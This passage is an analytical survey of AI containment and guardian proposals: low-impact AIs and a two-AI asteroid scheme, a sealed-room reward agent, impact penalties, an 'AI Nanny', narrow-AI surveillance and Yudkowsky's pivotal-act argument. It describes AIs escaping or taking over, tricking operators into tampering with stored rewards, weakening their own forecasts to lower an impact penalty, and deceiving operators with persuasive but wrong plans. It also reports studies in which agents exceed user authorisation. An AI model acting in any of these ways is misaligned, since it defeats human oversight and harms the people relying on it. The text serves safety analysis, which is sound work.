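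They therefore looked for ways to permit one chosen effect and penalise the rest. The simplest way is to leave the AI's message out of the comparison. If the AI is off, a random generator produces a message instead, and R compares worlds with the same message, whether it came from the AI or the generator. The AI then has no reason to influence the world by any other route, but the message itself could still be dangerous.

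A safer version permits the AI to bring about one particular result. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector picks one if the AI is off. A year later, if the chosen stock has beaten all the others, people announce that the pick was good. The AI's task is to bring about a world like one where the random selector got lucky, which would happen one time in a thousand. In effect, the AI makes a lucky outcome likely without making the world strange in other ways. Armstrong and Levinstein want the lucky outcome to be reasonably probable without the AI, because a world that almost never occurs by chance may be strange in other ways too.

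### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein's most elaborate proposal involves an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it if someone supplied the coordinates. A single low-impact AI would not provide them if asked, because saving the Earth would make the world enormously different from how it would have been with the AI off.

For simplicity, suppose that R measures only whether the asteroid hits, that u is 1 for correct coordinates and 0 otherwise, and that μ is 100. Without the AI, the asteroid is certain to hit. If the AI aims the laser correctly, the asteroid is certain to miss, so R = 1 and the AI scores 1 − 100 = −99, compared with 0 if it outputs nothing.

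The solution is to divide the aiming between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate, and each is turned on by a separate signal that could fail. Alice is designed to give the correct x-coordinate and have a low impact in worlds where Bob is off, and to be indifferent to what happens in worlds where Bob is on. Bob is designed the same way for the y-coordinate, with the roles reversed. When either AI is off, a random number replaces the missing coordinate.

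If each signal independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, there are four possibilities:

| Alice | Bob | Chance | Result | Who cares about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 99.8001% | Laser hits the asteroid | Neither |
| On | Off | 0.0999% | Laser almost certainly misses | Alice |
| Off | On | 0.0999% | Laser almost certainly misses | Bob |
| Off | Off | 0.0001% | Laser almost certainly misses | Both |

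Alice is 99.9 per cent sure that Bob is on, but she considers only the worlds where he is off. In those worlds, the y-coordinate is a random number with, say, a one in a million chance of being right, so a correct x-coordinate from Alice raises the chance of saving the Earth from practically zero to one in a million. Her penalty is 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001, so she scores 0.9999 for answering correctly and 0 for staying silent. She therefore gives the right answer. Bob reasons in the same way, and the laser hits the asteroid with a probability of about 99.8 per cent.

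More reliable signals make success more likely. If each signal fails once in a million times, the laser hits with a probability of about 99.9998 per cent. This doesn't weaken Alice's motives, because she judges each action by what would happen if Bob were off, however unlikely that is. The penalty still gives her a reason to avoid most other harmful actions. Trying to escape and take over the world, for example, would cause a large change whether Bob was on or off.

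But the asteroid leaves a gap in this protection, because it hits in nearly all the worlds that Alice cares about. If she did something with delayed effects, such as planting a program that starts copying itself the following year, the impact might destroy the program before it made any difference, so her penalty would be close to zero. In reality, the Earth will almost certainly survive, and the program would survive with it.

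In a comment on Armstrong's *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether the example needs low-impact AIs. Given a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a system that only solves mathematical problems can find the coordinates. If the AI has to discover the physics itself, asking for the "correct x coordinate" can be dangerous, because the AI might find an unintended way for its output to influence the world. Since the physics of asteroids is well known, Kosoy's point favours a specialised solver for this task. The two-AI design would matter more for problems that nobody can state mathematically, where the coordinates would be harder to define and check.

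### What goes wrong when the AIs can look around

The plan requires Alice and Bob to know very little. It breaks down if they are robots that walk up to the laser and aim it by hand. Alice, who cares only about worlds in which Bob is off, would see him moving about. To act sensibly, she would need a complicated explanation for what she sees, perhaps that somebody has built a convincing fake. Armstrong and Levinstein concluded that the robots' behaviour would probably become undefined, and that they would be unlikely to go on aiming the laser safely.

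One possible repair is for each AI to work out general rules for having a low impact while assuming that the other is off, and to build a robot that follows those rules in every case. "Don't take over the world" would be a good rule. But "do nothing if the other AI is off, and start a nuclear war if it is on" is equally harmless as long as the other AI is off. A person can see that the second rule is artificial, but it is hard to define what makes it so. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem with the invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the evidence alone doesn't show whether to predict that emeralds examined later will be green or grue.

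Armstrong tried to rule out such artificial categories in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. He would let the AI define the robot's goals only in terms of events whose probability changes by at most a factor of 100 depending on whether the other AI is on. Seeing the other robot walk around would fail this test, since it would almost never happen if the other AI were off. The robot would therefore have no reason to change its behaviour when it saw its partner. An asteroid impact would pass if the laser made one only about ten times less likely.

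But a hundredfold increase in the probability of nuclear war would also fall within the limit. The discussion below the post considered a twofold limit, with an exception for deflecting the asteroid. Armstrong had said from the start that he wasn't sure the idea was sound, and in the discussion he conceded that it might have a fatal flaw. This is a serious limitation, because the main reason to use a general AI is to handle jobs that require observing and reacting to the world.

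The penalty may also be unstable. Ordinary goals are about the state of the world, but the AI calculates R from its own predictions, so it could change the penalty by changing how it makes those predictions. For example, an AI that became worse at forecasting might see little difference between the world with it and the world without it, and conclude that its impact was low. An AI that cared about low impact should want to avoid this, but Armstrong and Levinstein did not find that argument fully reassuring. They noted that an agent whose goal is not a utility function will generally try to change that goal if it can.

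Combining several low-impact AIs can also cause problems. Arbital describes two AIs that share a task, each ready to take over if the other fails. Each can reason that the task would get done without it and so count its own impact as almost nothing, even though together they change a great deal. An AI could also build its own backup to lower its later impact penalties. The asteroid plan depends on a similar effect, since two AIs that each have a low impact by their own measure jointly save the planet. Designers would have to allow this effect for the laser and prevent it everywhere else.

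### An AI with nothing to gain outside its room

Cohen and colleagues avoid the need to measure impact. Their sealed-room agent is designed to maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens, so changing the outside world shouldn't increase that reward. They call an agent "unambitious" if it doesn't seek arbitrary power. They prove two main results, one about their agent's ability and one about its safety.

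The result about ability assumes that the agent begins by giving at least some probability to the true description of its environment, and to the true description of how its human mentor behaves. In some episodes the mentor chooses the actions and the agent learns from them. The more the agent expects to learn, the more often this happens, but the probability falls towards zero over time. Let V be the expected reward in an episode. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1,

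lim inf (V_agent − V_mentor) ≥ 0

as the number of episodes grows. In other words, the agent will fall short of the mentor by any given amount only a finite number of times. They expect it to do far better than the mentor in practice, but they don't prove this.

Safety is harder, because the agent has to learn where its rewards come from. It might correctly conclude that its reward is the number the operator enters, or it might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored. These two theories make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. If the agent believed the second, it could try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later alter the stored number, and the room alone doesn't prevent this.

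Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ units of memory receives a starting weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, every extra unit of memory halves the weight. The true theory has to keep track only of the room while the door is closed, and can update the outside world between episodes. A theory in which the agent's actions affect its rewards by way of the outside world has to keep track of more. Cohen and colleagues assume that, among sufficiently accurate theories, all of the dangerous ones need more memory than the true one. Given this assumption, they prove that the probability of the agent eventually using only harmless theories approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

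There is some indirect evidence for the memory assumption. Among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, those in larger environments used more memory. This is far from showing that the assumption would hold for an agent that models a room, an operator and the world outside.

For some tasks, the protection would also make the agent less useful. If an operator asked for a plan to deflect an asteroid, the agent would collect its reward long before any spacecraft launched. It would therefore aim to convince the operator, whether or not the plan was correct. Cohen and colleagues regard such deception as a fault people can fix by experimenting. After discovering a bad plan, for instance, a team could ask the agent for the best argument against the next one. This is reasonable if people can test the plan beforehand, as astronomers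 could with an orbit. It is much less reassuring for a plan to stop a hostile AI, because the first real test might be the attack.

### Later impact measures

Researchers have since developed impact penalties that they can calculate in small simulated worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two of the main ones. Relative reachability, from 2019, penalises an agent for making desirable states harder to reach, which discourages irreversible actions. Attainable utility preservation, from 2020, gives the agent a set of additional goals and penalises actions that greatly change how well it could pursue them. An action that greatly affects many different goals is likely to affect what people care about too, even if nobody has specified what that is. This method resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion of checking the AI's effect on a large set of utility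 functions.

These methods usually compare the result of an action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains. This baseline is easier to calculate than one in which the AI never ran. But attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own future options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, and an action could harm somebody else without changing those options.

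*Calibrating Conservatism* also addresses the choice of μ, replacing the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts while the system runs. The method provides formal guarantees on how often the system will break its limits. This is real progress on tuning, at least where people can survive a violation and learn from it, but the guarantees are less useful when a single violation could be fatal.

Tests show that current AI agents with broad abilities sometimes go beyond a limited task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks to 11 leading models and found side effects that the user had not authorised in 15.2 per cent of all runs and 12.8 per cent of runs that achieved the user's goal. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded the user's authorisation in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. Unclear instructions explain only part of this, because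 *Task Success Is Not Enough* still found unauthorised effects in an average of 8.4 per cent of cases when the request was not ambiguous.

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed 648 tasks, each with a permitted solution and a tempting shortcut that the user had not authorised. They tested 13 language models in more than 25,000 runs. For at least 86 per cent of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without breaking the rules, so the limits seldom made the work impossible. But the more capable models overstepped more often, with drift rates of 43 to 61 per cent among the strongest. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use because the tasks were designed to tempt the models, and the models were not using an impact penalty. Even so, greater capability went with less restraint in these tests, whereas a task-directed AGI would have to be much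 more capable than a specialised system and also keep more strictly to its instructions.

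## The case for a system whose only goal is to prevent extinction

A task-directed AI starts a task only when someone orders it to, which is a drawback if the danger arrives before anyone gives the order. The third form of the proposal is a permanent guardian, an AI that keeps watch and acts on its own, with protection as its only final goal.

Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, gives a reason for wanting a system whose only goal is to prevent extinction. If every project to build advanced AI carries some risk that the AI will improve too quickly for anyone to control, people may survive the first few projects, but their chance of surviving all of them shrinks with each new one. If the risk is 2 per cent per project (an invented figure), the chance of surviving n projects is 0.98ⁿ, which is about one half after 34 projects and 13 per cent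 after 100. One careful project doesn't help much if careless ones continue, so somebody has to end the period of risk.

Dewey identifies four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the existential risk from a fast AI takeoff: international coordination, a sovereign AI, a project empowered by AI, and a decisive advantage from some other technology. The original "AI Nanny" is a sovereign AI. A later version, built from narrow systems, is closer to a project empowered by AI.

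### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a guardian that would keep the world under control while people learned how to build a superintelligence they could trust. Goertzel, an AI researcher, hopes for a good Singularity, in which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world, but he thought nobody yet knew how to make one go well. His nanny would be a general AI, perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would control a very large number of robots and be connected to surveillance systems around the world, robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars.

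Its built-in goals would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. They would also require it to stay open to thoughtful people who suggested that it was misreading its goals, and to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Until then, it would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals.

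Goertzel argues from four factual premises: nobody can in practice halt the advance of technology; as it advances, smaller and less skilled groups can do more damage; people also become less able to monitor what others are developing; and an AI nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. He adds the moral premise that a permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable, so he gives the nanny a fixed term.

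The 200 years would be for research, and Goertzel admitted that the number was arbitrary. If people solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, but he thought they would be safe and fairly happy in the meantime. If they hadn't solved it after 200 years, they could launch the nanny again. His journal article from the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny designed to prevent the Singularity permanently.

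The limits on the nanny have gaps. A commenter on Althaus's *LINK* (2011), a forum post about the essay, pointed out that people's objections to an action depend heavily on how it is presented. The nanny could divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking steps, or people might come to trust it so much that they object to nothing. Its openness to correction could also let someone persuade it to adopt a worse interpretation of its goals. The handover to a more intelligent AI is also awkward, because that AI is itself a threatening technology and preparing it would require research that the nanny is supposed to restrain.

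The argument that capable agents seek power did not worry Goertzel. He thought it applied mainly to AIs competing with rough equals, which the nanny would not have. But instrumental convergence, as Bostrom describes it, doesn't require competitors. Goertzel's defence is also odd because the nanny's builders would give it control of the world at the start and tell it to stop any technology that threatened its work, an instruction it might apply to a new off switch.

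Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected in 2012 that making an AI nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Goertzel had already rejected a stronger claim, that the nanny would be harder to build than the self-improving AI. An AI that doesn't rewrite itself mostly avoids the very difficult problem of keeping its goals stable through repeated rewrites. But its builders would still have to state the right goals, make sure the AI had adopted them, and keep some way to correct mistakes in a machine more capable than they are. Goertzel answered "Oops" to the possibility that somebody would discover a fatal flaw just after launch, and he conceded that he had no perfect solution to misinterpreted goals.

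### Whether preventing extinction is a narrow goal

Goertzel's nanny has more than one goal, since it would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. A purer example of a single-goal system is the "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence that interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from creating another. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) includes it in a summary of 12 possible futures from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. A more ambitious guardian would try to reduce every existential risk, a goal that is easy to state but that a very wide range of actions could serve.

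An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make the risk of human extinction this century as low as possible. If it does nothing, the risk is 10 per cent. If it advises governments and laboratories, they follow some of the advice and the risk falls to 9 per cent. If it takes control of everyone and blocks every dangerous act, the risk falls to 1 per cent. The AI takes control, because its goal gives no weight to freedom or consent, and it would do so even if control lowered the risk only to 8.9 per cent.

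Its designers could try to narrow the goal in several ways:

| Goal | Do nothing | Give advice | Take control | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | 10% | 9% | 1% | Control |
| Lowest risk from asteroids | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.01% | Control |
| Lowest risk from asteroids, with 1 point added for taking control | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.01 | Advice |
| Lowest total risk, using advice only | 10% | 9% | Not allowed | Advice |
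| Total risk of 9% or less | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Either |
| Total risk of 5% or less | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Control |

An AI whose goal is restricted to one hazard still has a reason to take control, because if it ruled every country it could order them all to build interceptors. But the gain is so tiny that even a 1-point penalty for side effects is enough to change its choice. The same penalty would not change the choice of the AI that minimises total risk, which would still prefer a score of 2 to a score of 9.

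Restricting an AI to one method works only if that method is harmless. Suppose the adviser could also persuade governments to put everyone under its supervision, which would reduce the risk to 2 per cent. Persuasion is a kind of advice, so the adviser would choose it over honest suggestions that reduced the risk only to 9 per cent.

A bounded target helps if a mild action can reach it. Advice is enough to reach a target of 9 per cent, though the designers would need another rule to make the AI choose advice over control. If the target is 5 per cent, only control is enough. If Yudkowsky is right that no sufficiently weak act would prevent an AI catastrophe, the real situation resembles the last row of the table.

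Whether the AI would take control or only give advice also depends on what counts as failure. If permanent rule by an AI counts as a collapse of humanity's prospects, taking control makes an existential catastrophe certain, so an AI that minimises existential risk would give advice instead. But it would then need to know which futures are good enough to preserve humanity's prospects, and that requires knowing much of what people mean by human values. For example, it would have to judge whether the Gatekeeper's world is good enough, where people are alive but technological progress is "forever stymied". The goal of preventing extinction is easier to define, but it allows almost any treatment of the survivors.

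The abilities such a system needs are broad under either definition. Suppose a group is secretly training a dangerous AI in a rented warehouse. To stop it, the guardian would have to:

- notice the purchases of chips and electricity, and distinguish the project from ordinary computing;
- predict what the group will do if it learns that someone is watching;
- know which officials have the authority to intervene, and what to do if they refuse or have taken bribes;
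- anticipate the new AI's own moves if it is already running;
- act in any country, including one whose government is protecting the project.

The system would also have to predict the effects of its own interventions, since a raid on a foreign laboratory could start a war. If its goal covered every existential risk, it would need to understand pathogens and nuclear weapons too. A system with all these abilities would be a general AI with worldwide reach.

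### A nanny made of narrow systems

One commenter on Althaus's post pointed out that the nanny's equipment might matter more than its intelligence, since even mildly intelligent systems could do a great deal of good with so many robots and connected machines. Turchin develops a similar idea in *Narrow AI Nanny*. He accepts Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection and concludes that the nanny should not be superintelligent.

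Turchin argues that general AI must not exist, because nobody can prove that a self-improving system is safe or test it in small steps. But he also thinks it must exist, because only powerful AI can stop other people from building general AI and protect the world from other dangers. He proposes to resolve this contradiction by removing the generality. The AI nanny would get its power from large amounts of data and other resources, with people directing a collection of specialised systems.

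The first step is for one actor to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take over the world. Turchin suggests that narrow AI could help by calculating how to disarm an enemy's nuclear forces, finding the enemy's weapons and secrets, designing cheaper missiles and drones, or planting malicious code in military networks. A government might be able to force its rivals to accept inspections without fighting, by showing that it could disarm them. Turchin expects that a real advantage would require several of these systems together and might last no more than a year.

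He thinks this is most likely to happen in an intelligence service of a superpower, probably the American National Security Agency or its Chinese equivalent. Such a service already has data, money and skilled staff, and its government has nuclear weapons. It can also learn from published AI research without publishing its own.

An actor can safely use an advantage only if it knows it has one. In the 1940s the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, but vague Soviet claims in 1947 made it harder to tell how far ahead. Turchin therefore wants superiority in information to come first. His model is the bombe, the machine Alan Turing built to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The Allies could read German messages and infer that Germany had no comparable machine, because Germany would otherwise have adopted harder codes.

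The second step is to turn the advantage into what Turchin calls AI Police. The victorious government would ban the creation of superintelligence, install monitoring in every research centre capable of it, and use narrow AI to search for unauthorised projects and early signs of dangerous activity. The AI Police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without gaps in coverage. A system for breaking codes and analysing data could become part of the AI Police fairly directly, but a government that won with a system for planning nuclear wars would have to develop the monitoring quickly afterwards.

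Turchin calls the solution "dangerous but realistic" and does not recommend it. He prefers that countries cooperate peacefully through the United Nations, though he thinks they would still need AI Police.

His reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon succeeds in part. A program that flags suspicious purchases of chips has no plan for the world and no reason to resist shutdown. However, a guardian needs general ability, which the specialised systems lack. Officials supply it when they combine the findings, judge motives and decide whom to raid. This replaces the problem of controlling a superintelligence with that of controlling a government with unmatched power. People have more experience with the second problem, but they have handled it poorly.

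The plan also depends on narrow AI being strong enough to defeat human rivals before anyone builds general AI. Turchin wrote when narrow AI was advancing and general AI was lagging, but general-purpose models have since improved greatly. He doubted that anyone could make a complete model of world strategy without general AI. A government trying to carry out his plan now would probably use general-purpose models for much of the work, which would bring back some of the danger he hoped to avoid.

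### Surveillance, abuse and error

Goertzel agreed with critics that the AI nanny was odious. He compared it to government, which he also disliked but considered necessary, and asked them for a realistic alternative that was less odious. He argued that the nanny would be temporary and that the other choices might be worse.

Temporary powers often last longer than intended. A commenter on Althaus's post gave the example of Britain's income tax, which Sir Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and Parliament has renewed every year since. The nanny would be even harder to end because it would control the means of resisting it. Goertzel also suggested giving it a second term if the research had failed. Turchin's version has no fixed term and resembles the future that Tegmark calls "1984", in which a surveillance state run by people permanently prevents superintelligence.

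The nanny's builders could also secretly instruct it to obey only them. Goertzel replied that this would be dangerous for the builders, since others who suspected it might torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk. The threat of torture would not deter a government that could protect its engineers. An open project is a better answer, but Goertzel also conceded that one party might install the nanny without asking anyone else. Turchin, who is more pessimistic, warns that corrupt officials could use the system for private gain, and that a takeover would more likely serve national or sectarian aims than the prevention of superintelligence. If the attackers overestimated their advantage, they could start a world war. Power could also become dangerously concentrated without a nanny. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025)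 lists AI-enabled autocracies among the major challenges that rapid AI progress could bring.

Even an honest system would make mistakes. Suppose it watches 8 billion people, of whom 1,000 are planning a catastrophe, and it detects 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, so about one in 8,000 of the people flagged would be a plotter. Monitoring computing sites where people could train dangerous AI might work much better. If there were 10,000 large sites and ten of them were breaking the rules, the same error rates would produce about ten correct alarms and ten false ones. This favours inspecting sites over watching everybody, as long as dangerous AI requires large sites. If a small group could eventually build it with ordinary equipment, inspectors would have to look almost everywhere.

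The strongest reply to these objections is that people can recover from many kinds of bad government but not from extinction. In a related argument, summarised in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom says that if technology keeps advancing without safeguards, the means of causing a catastrophe will eventually reach people who want to cause one. To the extent that this is true, he argues, constant worldwide surveillance is worth considering. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of his argument, acknowledges that he offers this as one reason for surveillance and not as a final judgement.

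*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we can't safely assume technology will keep developing. The first objection matters less for runaway AI, because developers could cause the disaster by accident while trying to build something useful. The second weakens the case for a nanny more, because Goertzel's first premise is that nobody can stop technology from advancing.

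A rough calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Let r₀ be the risk of extinction without the guardian and r₁ the risk with it. Let q be the chance that the guardian leads to lasting tyranny, and let b be how bad that would be, where extinction is 1. Building it is worthwhile only if

r₀ − r₁ > q × b

With the invented figures used earlier, the guardian reduces the risk of extinction by 9 percentage points, from 10 to 1 per cent. If b is 0.5, the guardian is worth building when q is 10 per cent, because the expected loss is 5 points, but not when q is 30 per cent, because the loss is then 15 points. The 1 per cent figure also assumes that the guardian works as intended. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a mistake in its goals would kill everyone, building it increases the risk of extinction, even before counting the risk of tyranny.

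The threat of extinction therefore doesn't settle the question, especially if there are less drastic ways to gain time. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that people need not choose between holding back general AI and rushing ahead recklessly. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes the plan as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, which would allow time to make AI safe and prevent a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

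A decade is much less than 200 years, and the plan needs cooperation it may not get. But a nanny built by agreement would need even more cooperation, because governments would have to give up control of their territory as well as limit their AI projects. Without agreement, somebody would have to impose the nanny by force.

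## The case that no system is both harmless and strong enough

The AI nanny is one way to carry out a pivotal act, a single act that durably prevents anyone from destroying the world with AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) quotes Yudkowsky's claim, from the same year, that there are no "pivotal weak acts". Yudkowsky thinks no AI can be both passively safe, meaning too weak to cause a catastrophe even if its goals were wrong, and strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project.

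### Yudkowsky's argument step by step

Yudkowsky gave much of the reasoning in a long online conversation in September 2021, in which Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Together with the 2022 claim, it gives the following argument:

1. Soon after the first developers can build an AI able to destroy the world, many others will be able to build one too. Yudkowsky's best case was a gap of three months to two years.
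2. At least one of them will build it without making it safe, unless somebody stops them.
3. People can't stop them without AI. The developers who want to continue are about as capable as the people who want to stop them, and anyone who had a workable method could use it today.
4. An AI that stops them must therefore do something that people couldn't work out how to do themselves.
5. An AI that can do this could also cause a catastrophe if its goals were wrong.
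6. So no passively safe AI can carry out a pivotal act.

To show how much power he had in mind, Yudkowsky used the example of tiny self-copying machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the kind of chip developers use to train AI. He didn't recommend this. He told Ngo that the act he was actually thinking of, which he didn't name, would be easier to do safely but was also politically unacceptable.

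The argument assumes that when people can't do a job, it's because they don't know how. Sometimes they know how but have too few workers. A government might know how to check the chip purchases and electricity use of every large computing site, but lack the staff to do it in time. A program that did the checking would need only skills that a trained inspector has, and it might be no more dangerous than a spam filter. Yudkowsky could reply that the government would still have to act on the results, and that its unwillingness to act is the real obstacle.

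An AI can also have a superhuman ability without being able to cause a catastrophe, as chess engines do. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the further claim that stopping every AI project takes the same abilities as causing a catastrophe. This is plausible for melting GPUs, because an AI that could design machines to destroy the world's chips could probably design machines to kill everyone. It is much less obvious for the program that checks electricity records.

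His claim covers only acts that stop dangerous AI. A harmless system that deflects asteroids wouldn't refute it, and the claim gives no reason to think such a system is impossible. It implies only that people who built one would still be in danger from AI.

### Narrow when safe, unlimited when useful

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement. A page on the If Anyone Builds It website compares many proposals for safe AI to a shell game, a street trick in which the pea is never under the cup the player chooses. When asked how the AI might do harm, supporters describe a system that works only in some small domain, but when asked how it would save the world, they imagine that this domain happens to contain whatever the world needs. To avoid this, supporters would have to describe one definite system and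 answer both questions about it.

The plan to have an AI persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI runs into this problem. If good arguments are enough, people can present them now, and according to the website, officials in Washington have been surprisingly receptive. Otherwise, the AI must be able to change the minds of people who know its reputation and don't want their minds changed. Once a world leader had met with it and come away with completely different views, few others would agree to meet with it. An AI that could succeed anyway could probably also manipulate its operators.

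In a middle case, an AI strengthens honest arguments by finding evidence or checking forecasts. That could be useful and fairly safe, but its supporters couldn't assume that it would win over politicians whom good arguments had failed to persuade.

Yudkowsky also uses driving as a comparison. Nobody can train an AI to drive red cars very well and leave it unable to drive blue ones, because both require nearly the same skills. Developers might be able to train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but its safety would then depend on its goals rather than its abilities. On the website, driving red cars stands for superhuman persuasion, and driving blue cars stands for many other tasks that require general reasoning.

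The comparison is only as good as the similarity between the tasks, and playing Go has much less in common with persuading a minister than driving a red car has with driving a blue one. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* records Ngo's point that programs had surpassed people at chess, Go and StarCraft without coming close to general ability. He said the same of progress on protein folding.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that narrow systems exist, but suspect that most narrow domains offer no way to save the world. Deep Blue's victory at chess was not an economic breakthrough, whereas ChatGPT made people expect one, a difference Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to ChatGPT's greater generality. But a technology's economic value is an imperfect measure of how well it protects people. Smoke alarms can save many lives without transforming the economy. The comparison with Deep Blue is more convincing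 for a job like stopping AI developers, who would adapt to attempts to stop them, than for detecting fires or asteroids.

### A machine that only outputs proofs

Some people would limit an AI to proving or disproving mathematical statements, as a commenter suggested to Armstrong. A simple checker could verify every step, so nobody would have to read the proof or trust the AI. A very cautious design could delete the proof after checking it and report only whether it was valid, which would leave the AI with almost no way to influence anybody.

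*If Anyone Builds It* argues that it is hard to find a statement whose proof would prevent the next developer's AI from acquiring a biology laboratory and ruining the future. "I am safe to use" would first have to be translated into exact mathematics, and anyone who could do that for an enormous trained network would know so much about intelligence that they could probably design a safe AI without the proof. Another suggestion, a worldwide ban on every AI except theorem provers, might work, but the protection would come from the ban rather than the theorem provers.

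Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would be delighted to find such a statement. As an example, he imagined aliens promising humanity a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. A program might find the proof by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work, but he thought it would be much easier than building the other kinds of AI that might save the world. If somebody found a real theorem with the same effect, he would want researchers to turn to it at once.

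In November 2026, AI proved two theorems that show how much a famous result can change. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports the first. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that computers can check. Independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". It grew to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

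The second theorem is VP ≠ VNP. As 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of it about four hours apart on 24 November, Beijing time. It concerns quantities such as the permanent, a number that people can calculate from any square grid of numbers. As Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, explains, it differs from a better-known quantity, the determinant, only in having plus signs throughout. For a grid whose rows are 1 2 and 3 4:

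permanent = 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10

determinant = 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2

There is a fast way to calculate the determinant of even a very large grid. VP ≠ VNP means that there is no fast way to calculate the permanent using only arithmetic, and that the number of steps must eventually exceed any fixed power of the grid's size.

Neither theorem obviously makes the world safer from AI. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis. VP ≠ VNP limits what can be computed efficiently with arithmetic, but it doesn't limit what a trained network will do or what a company may train. Developers could still build all the same systems after both announcements. This supports Yudkowsky's view that even a great advance in mathematics need not be a pivotal act.

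The proofs may be better evidence of danger than of protection. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the announcement to a private company revealing it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams also considers that the intelligence behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. But he notes that improving AI models may require similar mathematical skills, so even this limited intelligence could speed up AI development.

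These results show that an AI can make dramatic progress in mathematics without causing a catastrophe. Ngo had asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled this out, and Yudkowsky had said that his view ruled out very little. Because Claude is a general-purpose model, the results don't show whether anyone can build a superhuman prover that lacks other abilities.

### Proofs about AI systems

Mathematicians didn't choose their famous conjectures for their relevance to AI, so other statements might be more useful to prove. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes using mathematical proof to control AI systems. Researchers would first work out how a trained network operates and express this in a form they can reason about. They could then try to prove what the system can't do. This approach is appealing because an AI can't do something provably impossible, however intelligent it is, and checking a proof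 takes little computation.

Some useful properties are much easier to define than safety, which is a good reply to the complaint that nobody knows what to prove. For example, engineers might specify exactly what it means for a chip to reject every program without a valid licence, and an AI might prove that a certain design always does so. If every advanced chip worked this way, regulators could control who trains large models.

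However, the proof would apply to the chip's design, and a real chip can behave differently. An attack called Rowhammer flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells, which a proof about the chip's logic might rule out. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked whether Critch's hope for a much more secure internet included protection against Rowhammer. Another commenter argued that the threat was exaggerated, because the attacker must know the exact hardware and software, run code on the target and have enough uninterrupted time, and because the attack fails against a system in which three separate computers compare their results. Purpose-built hardware might therefore come close to matching the proven design, but governments would still have to make all the chipmakers use it.

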